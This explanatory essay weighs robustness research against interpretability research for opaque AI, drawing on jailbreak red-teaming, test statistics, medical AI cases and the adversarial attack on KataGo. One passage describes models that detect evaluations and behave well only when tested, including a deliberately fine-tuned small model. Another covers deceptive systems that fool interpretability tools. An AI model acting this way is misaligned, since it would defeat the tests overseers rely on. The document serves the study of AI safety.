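# Whether opaque AI systems call for robustness research before interpretability research

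## Opacity, robustness, interpretability and what testing can show

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. Chatbots, image classifiers and the strongest Go programs all rely on neural networks. Nobody can fully explain how a large network gets from its inputs to its outputs, and people who work on AI safety disagree about what to do first in response. Some would start by making these systems withstand attack and unfamiliar conditions, since people can check this without understanding how the systems work. Others would start by finding out what goes on inside, since outside checks can miss the failures that matter most. Hardly anyone explicitly defends a strict order, though, and most authors hold only one or two of the premises it would need.

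### Trained, not written

Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the example of a delivery app in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that option into the code. But when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody wrote in its choice of words or its occasional mistakes.

The parts of a network are simple. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and, if the total is high enough, passes a signal to the next layer. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and, when the output is wrong, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers choose the layout, the data and the algorithm, but the training process sets the weights. As Fleisher (2022) notes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable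 AI*, developers can know all of these basic details and still not know why the system does what it does, or why it is reliable.

Fleisher distinguishes opacity that comes from trade secrecy, opacity to people without the technical training to read a system, and opacity to the experts who built it. Publishing a model's weights addresses only the first. Even then, the weights are expensive to use. In the talk *Resilience and Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Bau (2024) pointed out that the open model Llama 3 405B takes up 1.6 terabytes and needs about $2 million of hardware, even for small experiments. Someone who can afford the hardware then has some 405 billion unlabelled numbers. The opacity that divides the two camps is that people can see a network's numbers but cannot say how they produce its behaviour.

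### Robustness and security

Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs are unfamiliar or chosen by an attacker. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates unfamiliar inputs with a classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs and is then shown a fish, which it has no way to label correctly. People cannot always guess which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model, because two pictures that look alike to a person may be very different to the network.

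For attackers there is an exact definition, at least for classifiers. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, take a classifier f, an input x whose correct label is y, and a small distance ε. The classifier is robust at x if

for every x′ within distance ε of x, f gives x′ the label y.

An x′ that breaks the condition is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. In one illustration, turning a single pixel green makes a network read a red traffic light as a green one. The condition must hold for every input in the neighbourhood, so a single failure refutes it, however high the model's average score.

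Language models have no obvious ε, because there is no obvious way to measure the size of a change in wording. The usual attack on them is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it was trained or filtered to refuse. Testers usually look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail. Agents take many steps with real tools, so judging a single answer is not enough. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for assessing whole sequences of actions, since a small early error can grow into a serious one.

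Security and robustness overlap but are not the same. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use "safety" for avoiding unintended harm and "security" for resisting deliberate attack. They compare a message corrupted by noise with one altered by an attacker: a checksum detects the noise, but the attacker can recompute the checksum. Similarly, defences against accidents can be useless against deliberate attacks. Security also covers the theft of a model's weights, which robustness does not prevent.

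### Interpretability and explainability

Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally and how that produces its behaviour. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer a network into parts and interactions that people can understand. Researchers work from the network's weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Methods that use these are called white-box, and methods that use only inputs and outputs are called black-box. One obstacle is that many single units respond to a jumble of unrelated things, as Amodei describes from Anthropic's early work. He attributes this to superposition, in which the network stores more features (patterns in the activations that stand for recognisable concepts) than it has units, so the features overlap.

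Explainability means giving reasons for individual outputs, often with a separate method applied afterwards. LIME, one of Fleisher's examples, fits a simple linear equation that imitates the network around a single case, such as a loan application, and uses the equation to identify which facts about the applicant counted most. Critics call such explanations rationalisations because the network did not compute that equation. Fleisher replies that scientists also learn from models that misdescribe their subject. Someone can value interpretability but not explainability, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about the other.

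### The two arguments

The case for robustness first runs as follows.

1. Large networks will stay opaque for the period that matters.
2. Harm comes from what a system does, that is, from its behaviour.
3. People can test and harden behaviour without understanding what produces it.
4. So hardening should come first.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott come close to the premise that AI systems will stay opaque. They note that an advanced model's weights run to terabytes, and they doubt that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp could cover them. A summary would probably leave out the unusual cases, where the danger often lies. They add that safety work can progress without mechanistic understanding. But they don't hold the whole argument for putting robustness research before interpretability research. They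 recommend representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many units at once, so it is white-box work and a kind of interpretability.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, was an early argument that robustness research is urgent. It holds that even the most advanced systems are open to adversarial attack, and that this causes serious problems for existing plans to align AI with human intentions. For example, if one network grades another, the grades are unreliable when strange inputs can fool the grader. This makes robustness important, but it doesn't show that interpretability research should wait.

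There is decent evidence that developers can make a model harder to attack, up to a point, without understanding how it works inside. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, red-teamers at the institute needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) for one model generation and several hours for a later one, a roughly 40-fold increase. They measured this improvement entirely from outside the models, and they still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

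The case for interpretability first has a different shape.

1. Tests only sample behaviour.
2. The worst failures are rare, or need a trigger, or stay hidden while anyone is looking.
3. Only a model's internals reveal such failures.
4. So understanding should come first.

Amodei accepts the premises about testing. He writes that people discover jailbreaks only by trial, and that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence of deceit, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find terrorists. His "MRI for AI" would be used alongside the methods developers already use to train and align models, and he does not call for robustness work to stop. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) likewise presents interpretability as a complement that may expose hidden goals that behavioural methods overlook.

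Bau adds a reason that does not depend on deceit. Bau is concerned with what happens after a failure that nobody foresaw, whereas red-teaming prepares a system for failures that somebody has thought of. In July 2024, a faulty software update took down a Zurich hotel's management system. The staff could still let guests in and take payment by hand, because they understood those jobs. But they could not stop the lights from coming on every hour, because they did not understand what the system was doing and had no way to override it.

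The case for looking inside models depends mostly on the premise that only their internals reveal the worst failures, which is also the easiest premise to doubt. Neel Nanda, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, once accepted something close to it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he grants that a deceptive system can say whatever its testers want to hear, while faking its internal processes seems much harder. But he objects that people who reason this way hold black-box tests to a standard that white-box tools do not meet either. Superposition and errors in the best current tools already prevent confident conclusions, even about models that are not trying to hide anything. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which made the case for looking inside earlier, describes a similar limit. If auditors find that a model has learned a dangerous goal,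 they can discard it and train another, but this works only while the model is not actively deceiving their tools.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. In April 2025 Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, powerful systems would exist for several years before anyone could interpret them well, which is close to what the robustness-first argument assumes. Amodei proposes to shorten this gap by speeding up interpretability research and using any lead over rival countries to give that research more time. Someone who doubts that either will happen has good reason to put more effort into robustness.

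A third position is that neither comes first. Nanda expects neither approach to give highly reliable safeguards against systems far smarter than people, and so recommends a portfolio of imperfect ones. This helps only if the safeguards make different mistakes. If a test of a model's behaviour and a test of its internals each miss one dangerous model in ten, together they miss one in a hundred when their errors are independent, but the second test adds nothing when both miss the same models. There is also a case for treating the two fields as one problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Bereska notes that researchers have several competing theories of why adversarial examples exist but agree on none, and proposes using interpretability to explain the weakness.

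### Three meanings of "first"

People who say that one kind of research should come first may mean any of these:

- A prerequisite in time. Nobody should build or deploy a powerful system until the favoured research has reached some standard. Amodei leans this way when he calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.
- A larger share of people and money. Hendrycks and Hiscott want fewer resources for mechanistic interpretability, and Amodei wants more. Both could be satisfied or disappointed without anyone delaying a release.
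- Greater weight in a decision to deploy. The forum post *Interpretability is the best path to alignment* proposes that an audit of a powerful system should require a "mechanistic report" as well as red-teaming, so that good test results alone would not be enough. The same question of weight arises in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

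How much to fund interpretability research and how much to rely on its current findings can easily have different answers. A funder might put most of its money into interpretability because the field is immature, and for the same reason give its findings little weight in next month's release decision. Evidence that a tool works badly today is a reason not to rely on it now, but is much less useful for deciding whether to fund it.

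### What a clean test record proves

Both arguments rest on a view of what testing can show, and part of that is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of every other trial. The chance that it gets through n trials with no failure is (1 − p)^n. Now find the failure rate at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

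Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

If a system completes about 3/p trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p. For a rate of one in a million, this takes about three million trials. If one trial fails, the same claim requires about 4.7 million. The 95% describes the method's reliability. If the true failure rate were p or higher, a run this long without failures would occur at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the system is safe, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

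Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators also use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Expected failures at that rate in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100,000 |
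| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 100 |

The right-hand column is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate, the same calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to language models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares eight public test suites with figures like these. No harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited suite, would put the harm rate below 0.57%, and the largest of the eight suites has only 2,100 items. A clean result is still strong evidence against harms that would turn up once in a hundred prompts. For very rare harms, no practical number of prompts is enough, and another kind of evidence is needed.

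*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers software that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies side by side would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Modelling the software's internal structure did not solve the problem, because the models assumed that separately written versions of a program fail independently, which no feasible experiment could confirm. By structure, Butler and Finelli meant an arrangement of redundant programs, so the result does not transfer directly to interpretability. But it does suggest that evidence from inside a system rests on assumptions that also need testing.

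The figure of three million is often too low, because prompts are rarely independent. Test writers tend to produce them in families, from a template or by paraphrase. If each family has 25 prompts with a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's correction makes 520 prompts equivalent to about 150 independent ones. Running each prompt only once can also mislead, because language models' answers are partly random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 answers for each combination of model, prompt and randomness setting. Estimated failure rates were near zero with few samples and settled at a higher level only after a moderate number of repeats.

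Testers can sometimes use fewer than 3/p trials. If a disaster requires an agent to pass through several stages, they can start trials at each stage and multiply the resulting bounds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adapts this old statistical idea to agents. For example, suppose there are three stages, and the agent has less than a one in a hundred chance of getting through each stage it reaches. About 1,200 clean trials in all would support a bound of one in a million, compared with about three million under the 3/p rule. The method requires testers to know the stages in advance, and there must be no other route to the disaster.

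Attackers also invalidate the calculation, because the formula assumes that inputs in use come from the same source as inputs in the test. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in a billion. Three million random prompts would expose the fault with a probability of about 0.3%. But an attacker searches for the bad prompt, using each attempt to guide the next, and can then reuse it and publish it for others. The failure rate for people who use that prompt may be close to 100%, and the absence of failures in the test puts no limit on it.

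The natural remedy is for testers to search too, and a skilled search can provide far more evidence than extra prompts. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates for a red-team campaign that would break nine in ten unsafe models but only one in ten safe ones. If the campaign fails to break a model, that result provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. To measure the nine-in-ten rate, a laboratory would have to run the campaign on a model it knows to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report doing so.

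The calculation also fails if the system behaves differently under test, and more trials do not help. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers a model that can pick up any signal correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompts. A model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only when it detects the signal can then produce identical test data, so no statistic computed from those data can separate them. To show that ordinary training can produce this pattern, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which complied when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverged when the same intent was only implicit. Because the model was built for this purpose, it is not evidence of how common the problem is. But the capacity also exists in models that nobody built as demonstrations. The *International AI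 Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), found that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to the announcement in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

This result is the best theoretical support for the interpretability-first argument. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verifying alignment would require information beyond inputs and outputs, but it remains open whether existing white-box tools can supply that information. The result also doesn't rule out making the signal harder for a model to detect. Nanda suggests setting traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions, or editing its written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it. It is hard to measure how well such tricks work on a given model, because a laboratory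 would have to calibrate them on another model, which may be worse at spotting a test.

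## Medical AI: validate the system or explain it

An early version of this dispute took place in medicine, where doctors already rely on drugs and machines they cannot explain. When developers began offering hospitals neural networks that read scans or predict deaths, many people wanted explanations for the networks' outputs. Others thought good evidence of performance should be enough.

Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, defended the use of opaque models in 2019. Holm had asked colleagues in the physical sciences and engineering why they avoided deep learning, and most answered that they did not know how to interpret the results. But people often accept human judgement without knowing where it comes from, and Holm thought an opaque model worth using in three situations. The first is when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right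 one, as in advertising. The second is when the model gives the best results available, as in helping radiologists detect cancers. The third is when its output prompts research. For example, a network trained to diagnose a diabetic eye disease could also distinguish men's retinas from women's, a difference nobody had noticed, and researchers then looked for the cause.

Safety depends mostly on the claim about best results, which Holm said holds only if users can assess the consequences of errors and define "best" unambiguously. Holm also warned that a brittle model may have blind spots that cause spectacularly bad decisions, which leaves open how to find them.

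The Communications of the ACM article *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?* retells a question about this choice that Cassie Kozyrkov, then Google's chief decision scientist, posed in 2018. A traveller must choose between two spaceships. One has never flown but comes with exact equations for how it works. Nobody knows how the other one flies, but it has passed many tests and made years of successful flights, including the trip the traveller is about to take. The article leaves the question open. If the traveller were going somewhere new, however, the flight record would be much weaker evidence, while the equations would be as good as before.

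Kozyrkov's own advice on testing allows for this. In VentureBeat's *Google's chief decision scientist* (2019), Kozyrkov recommends testing a system on relevant real data that it hasn't seen before, and adding a safety net no matter how well it performs. A student who has never made a mistake can be more dangerous than a mediocre one, because nobody prepares for the first mistake.

### Trials instead of explanations

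In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Science, 2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues advise medical regulators to favour testing over a strict requirement that black-box decisions be explained. Lawmakers were then moving towards requiring such explanations.

The article objects only to after-the-fact explanations such as LIME's, in which a simple formula imitates the black box. The imitation is imperfect, since a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary. A doctor who reads the formula may gain only what the article calls "ersatz understanding". Two nearly identical scans can also get quite different explanations. If regulators approved only systems that a simple formula can approximate, they might rule out the most accurate ones for tasks such as image recognition.

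Babic and colleagues have no such objection to models whose own formula people can read, such as a short decision tree, and would insist on one for some purposes. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one, they think it owes patients a procedure that people can inspect in advance, even if that procedure is somewhat less accurate. They think accuracy matters more for a network that detects irregular heartbeats.

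They want evidence of how a device performs "in the hands of its intended users" rather than explanations, and for at least some higher-risk devices they want that evidence to come from well-designed clinical trials. They compare this to prescribing drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, but they know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. In 2021 this comparison overstated the evidence behind most AI devices, because the FDA had cleared them through a route that requires a developer to show substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, usually without any clinical trial. Dropping the demand for explanations would therefore not by itself have led to trials.

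In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) extend the criticism to law and call after-the-fact explanations "insincere-by-design". They would prefer regulators to choose openly between a readable model and a more accurate one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that this choice comes up often, and proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well.

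The philosopher of statistics Mayo (2022) replies in *The AI/ML Wars* that someone still has to establish how well each model performs, and that a success rate can mislead. If a machine succeeds with 90% of patients and a surgeon with 80%, the surgeon may have had the harder cases.

### Shen's argument that running a model is enough

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a more general claim. Interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting an AI system, while the ability to run it at will is both. Shen arrives at this by treating an AI system as a tool, a function f that turns inputs into outputs, and by asking what a person trusts it to do. The answer is a "trust contract" with three parts: the inputs the system will meet in use, the tasks that measure its behaviour on them, and a rule for what counts as success. How far to trust the system is then a probability,

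P(f fulfils the contract | B),

where B is the available evidence about how f behaves.

The items in B are "behaviour certificates", each of which pairs some evidence with a conclusion about behaviour. For example, the evidence might be a model's average error on held-out data (examples that developers kept out of training), and the conclusion might be that it will make similar errors on other data of that kind. The calculation that derives a maximum failure rate of about 3/n from a clean test run also fits this form. Other certificates come from a system's design, such as a proof that the order of the inputs cannot affect its output. Shen would grade each certificate out of five for correctness, relevance to the contract, and how easily people can understand it. A mathematical proof might get five for correctness but only one or two for relevance.

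Shen then sets out a ladder of access to a model.

| Level | What a person can do | What the person can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, being unaware of the model | Nothing |
| 1 | Run it in a limited way | What inputs and outputs look like |
| 2 | Run it at will, without seeing inside | How it performs on any task and data |
| 3 | Run it at will and understand its internals | What it has learned and how it decides |

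The argument that level 2 is sufficient, and level 3 therefore unnecessary, is that a model's outputs determine whether it fulfils a contract. Someone who can run the model on any input can gather evidence about those outputs.

Shen uses the example of ordinary software to argue that understanding alone is not sufficient. Programmers may trust a very simple program after reading its code, but they also run tests on anything complicated. Theorems in computer science also show that some questions about some programs can only be answered by running them. Shen accepts that knowing the internals can be sufficient when both the model and the contract are simple enough.

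The claim of sufficiency follows almost directly from the definitions, but it assumes that a tester who can run a model on any input also has the right inputs and knows what the right outputs would be. Shen acknowledges that people often lack samples from the conditions of use and must reason from substitutes, and that the effort may be enormous. *Trust in AI* also lists strengths of interpretability. Interpretability can supply evidence with little or no data, helps when nobody has specified the contract properly, and is especially good at showing that a model will fail. For example, if analysts find that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, they know it will do badly on sauce without spoons.

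The argument also assumes that a model is deterministic and has no memory, so the same input always produces the same output. This assumption suits a medical risk calculator, which takes in a few dozen facts about a patient and cannot distinguish a test patient from a real one. It is less suited to language models that behave differently when tested. These models still fit the definition, because a test prompt and a real prompt are different inputs, but a certificate based on test prompts then supports conclusions only about test prompts, which is the limit Santos-Grueiro identified.

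In principle, someone with unlimited access could replay real users' inputs. But those inputs exist only after people have started to rely on the system, and an agent's inputs include websites, files and other people's replies, which nobody can recreate exactly. For these systems, being able to run the model at will still looks necessary but is no longer clearly sufficient. Current interpretability tools would not necessarily fill the gap.

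### The asthma rule

A project from the mid-1990s is the standard example for people who distrust black boxes. It aimed to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), recount, neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted facts about the patient. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

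The project was also trying a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One night it came up with the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger, but they thought the pattern was probably real and could see how it had come about:

1. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek care early.
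2. Hospitals usually admitted them straight away, often to intensive care.
3. This treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other pneumonia patients.
4. The models learned from facts about patients on arrival and from who later died, so they associated asthma with survival.
5. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home might send asthma patients home, without the treatment that had been saving them.

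The rule came from the readable method. The team inferred that the network had learned the same pattern, since it had trained on the same data and fitted it better. They knew of ways to repair this, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but rejected the network because it might have learned other such patterns that no rule had revealed. For instance, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have rated them as low-risk too. The team instead used logistic regression, which had also linked asthma to lower risk but let them change the weight by hand.

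About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the project's patients, 10.86% of whom had died, with a method that is both accurate and readable. Its formula is

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here g is a fixed rescaling, β₀ is a constant, and each x is one of 46 facts about the patient, such as age or heart rate. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one fact raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts, and people can view it as a heat map. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. An expert could set the asthma term to zero or redraw it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds heart disease to the list, and notes that the rule-based method missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease in the 1990s.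 So the team was right to worry about further faults, although reading one model had shown them only one.

The new model was readable without being less accurate. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests, a standard black-box method, and Caruana reports that it was as accurate as the best of the old networks. But the problem had 46 inputs, nearly all of which mean something to a doctor.

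### Whether validation would have caught the fault

The project did validate its models on new patients. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) describes eight models, each built on 9,847 cases and evaluated on another 4,352, mainly by their errors in predicting survival. This test could not expose the asthma problem because doctors had treated asthma patients in both groups the same way, so a model that predicted survival for them was usually right. Adding more patients, or patients from a second hospital that also rushed people with asthma into intensive care, would have strengthened the pattern.

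In Shen's terms, the certificate was correct but had little relevance to the contract. The test measured who dies under normal care, while the hospital needed to know who would die if sent home. Caruana points out that the same model would suit an insurer forecasting deaths, since the insurer does not change anyone's treatment.

A clinical trial of the kind that Babic and colleagues recommend could have caught the fault, because in a trial the model's advice affects what happens to patients. But catching it would depend on how the results were analyzed. In an invented example, one patient in ten has asthma, and under normal care 5% of asthma patients and 11% of the others die, or 10.4% overall. If the model's advice doubled deaths among asthma patients to 10% but reduced deaths among everyone else to 10%, the overall rate would fall to 10%. The model would appear successful unless somebody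 examined asthma patients separately, and by then some of them would have died. A trial might also miss the fault because doctors who know about asthma would ignore the advice.

There was an easier test that did not require a readable model. Someone could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in the patient records and checked whether the network's predicted risk went down, which requires level 2 access. A tester could do the same for each of the 46 inputs and all 1,035 pairs, and show the results to a doctor. So the asthma case is strong evidence against relying on held-out accuracy, but it does not refute Shen. The readable model helped by prompting a question that nobody had thought to ask. With either method, someone with medical knowledge has to recognise that the answer is dangerous.

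### Shortcuts in medical images

That test works because each input has a name. A scan has a huge number of pixels, and a network can pick up information from them that nobody listed as an input. Shen writes that developers of early medical networks often made the mistake of testing a model on data from one hospital and concluding that it would also work at another. One reason a model can fail at the second hospital is shortcut learning, in which it relies on something that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it.

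A network can use the hospital itself as a shortcut. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers pool 1,000 scans from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia with 1,000 from a hospital where 1% do. A network might ignore the lungs and learn only to recognise the first hospital's scans, perhaps from a marker in the corner, giving them all the same high score and all the others the same low one. In about 57% of random pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia comes from the first hospital and the other from the second, so the network ranks them correctly. In about 42% of pairs, both come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.57 + 0.21 = 0.78, even though the network doesn't use any signs of pneumonia in the scans.

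New scans from the same two hospitals would give the same inflated AUC, but it would drop to about 0.5 if testers scored each hospital separately or used scans from a third. Outside testing finds this kind of fault without an explanation of the model, because testers at the new hospital can check the model's output for each scan against the patient's diagnosis. In the asthma case, however, no record anywhere showed what would have happened to the same patients at home.

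Developers do not always run such tests before release. An introductory chapter on explainable AI, published by O'Reilly, describes a 2018 model for identifying diseases from chest X-rays. The model was very accurate on its validation data but performed very poorly in real settings.

This kind of testing shows that a model fails at a new hospital, but not what it was relying on. The usual tool for finding out is a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected the output. In an example from The Lancet Digital Health, discussed in Communications of the ACM, the map for a pneumonia diagnosis covered a large part of one section of a lung. A doctor could not tell whether the network had responded to a cloudy patch, the edge of the heart, or a texture from the imaging equipment. People tend to assume that the network used whatever they would have looked at themselves. A heat map might well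 show that a network relies on a marker in the corner of a scan, but it would be much less useful for detecting reliance on a texture spread across the lung.

### Explanations in the hands of doctors

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, replied to the critics. They accept that explanations can be wrong and cannot replace trials, but they call the choice between explanation and validation a "false dichotomy". They argue that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of human control. By this they mean that hospitals could adopt opaque systems quickly and on a large scale, the systems could become unreliable as patients or equipment change, and doctors who only carry out the outputs would be unable to notice.

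They also reject the comparison with drugs. They think AI is more like a radiography machine, which hospitals let only specialists operate because it can fail in ways that its operator needs to control. Trials also have weaknesses, such as unrepresentative patients and results that soon go out of date. Explanations are more useful for some kinds of data than for others. A doctor can judge whether a prediction should depend on a patient's glucose level, but judging a highlighted patch of pixels is much harder.

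They also claim that developers discard the vast majority of models before the test phase because explanation techniques show them to be clinically implausible. If this is true, explanations already spare patients many bad trials. But they give no figures, and the remaining models are not necessarily safe, since a model can look plausible and still be wrong.

In May 2025, *Beyond Explainability* renewed the case for validation and warned that simplifying a complex model to explain it may make it less precise.

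The claim about human control depends on whether explanations help people notice errors, and the experimental evidence is discouraging. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice*, report that explanations did not help people detect fraud or match papers with suitable reviewers. Shen cites a 2021 experiment in which people relied more on a transparent model than on a black box, even when the transparent one performed worse, and were less able to correct its mistakes. None of these tasks involved treating patients, and doctors might do better with explanations in their own field. But Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning for health, has the same worry about medicine. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi warns that advice that seems transparent can make people overconfident, and would use explanations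 to audit models for flaws and biases. The asthma rule was discovered in much this way, when developers took an odd result to the doctors at a project meeting, before any patient's care depended on it.

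## KataGo: attacks on a superhuman system nobody could read

The medical models went wrong without anyone attacking them, whereas researchers set out to make KataGo, a very capable Go network, fail. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The programmer David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and it became the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Many professionals use it to analyse games.

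There were good reasons to expect KataGo to be hard to attack. An attacker can only make legal moves. Every game also has an opponent who is trying to win, so a program that gets better at Go should get better at resisting attack. Image classifiers, by contrast, often lose some accuracy when developers make them more resistant to attack.

### A network and a search

KataGo's network takes in the board and some facts that ordinary code works out, including whether a stone has one, two or three liberties (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). One part of the network, the policy head, gives each possible move a probability. Another, the value head, estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

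A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses both to look ahead. It follows a promising line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, gets the network's evaluation of that position, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each repetition is called a visit, and more visits usually mean stronger play.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its policy head learns to imitate the results of the search, and its value head learns to predict who will win. By 2022, training had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. Without search, the network played about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 search visits per move it was much stronger than any human. In theory, an idealised version of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

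### The ring

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights. When the adversary searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary began with random weights and would have lost almost every game to a strong version, so it first played early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and then later ones with more search.

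The first adversary won by a trick. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while it was behind on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, and training the adversary took only 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. But when they repeated the attack on the patched program, they got an adversary with a different method:

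1. It makes a small, safe group inside KataGo's territory.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and the adversary loosely surrounds KataGo's surrounding stones, which now form a ring.
3. The adversary fills in the ring's liberties while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. It captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses stones that a weak human player could have saved.

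This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, after training with a little under 14% of the compute that KataGo had used. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits per move and 72% of 50 when it had ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The adversary used 600 visits per move and loses to human amateurs, so it had not simply become better at Go.

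People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong amateur player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are stronger than any human.

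### Attack came before understanding

Nobody needed to understand KataGo's network to find this flaw, because the attack used only the network's inputs and outputs (level 2 on Shen's ladder of access). Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for three years without finding it. In a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), David Wu estimates that large rings of this kind whose safety is in doubt probably occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand.

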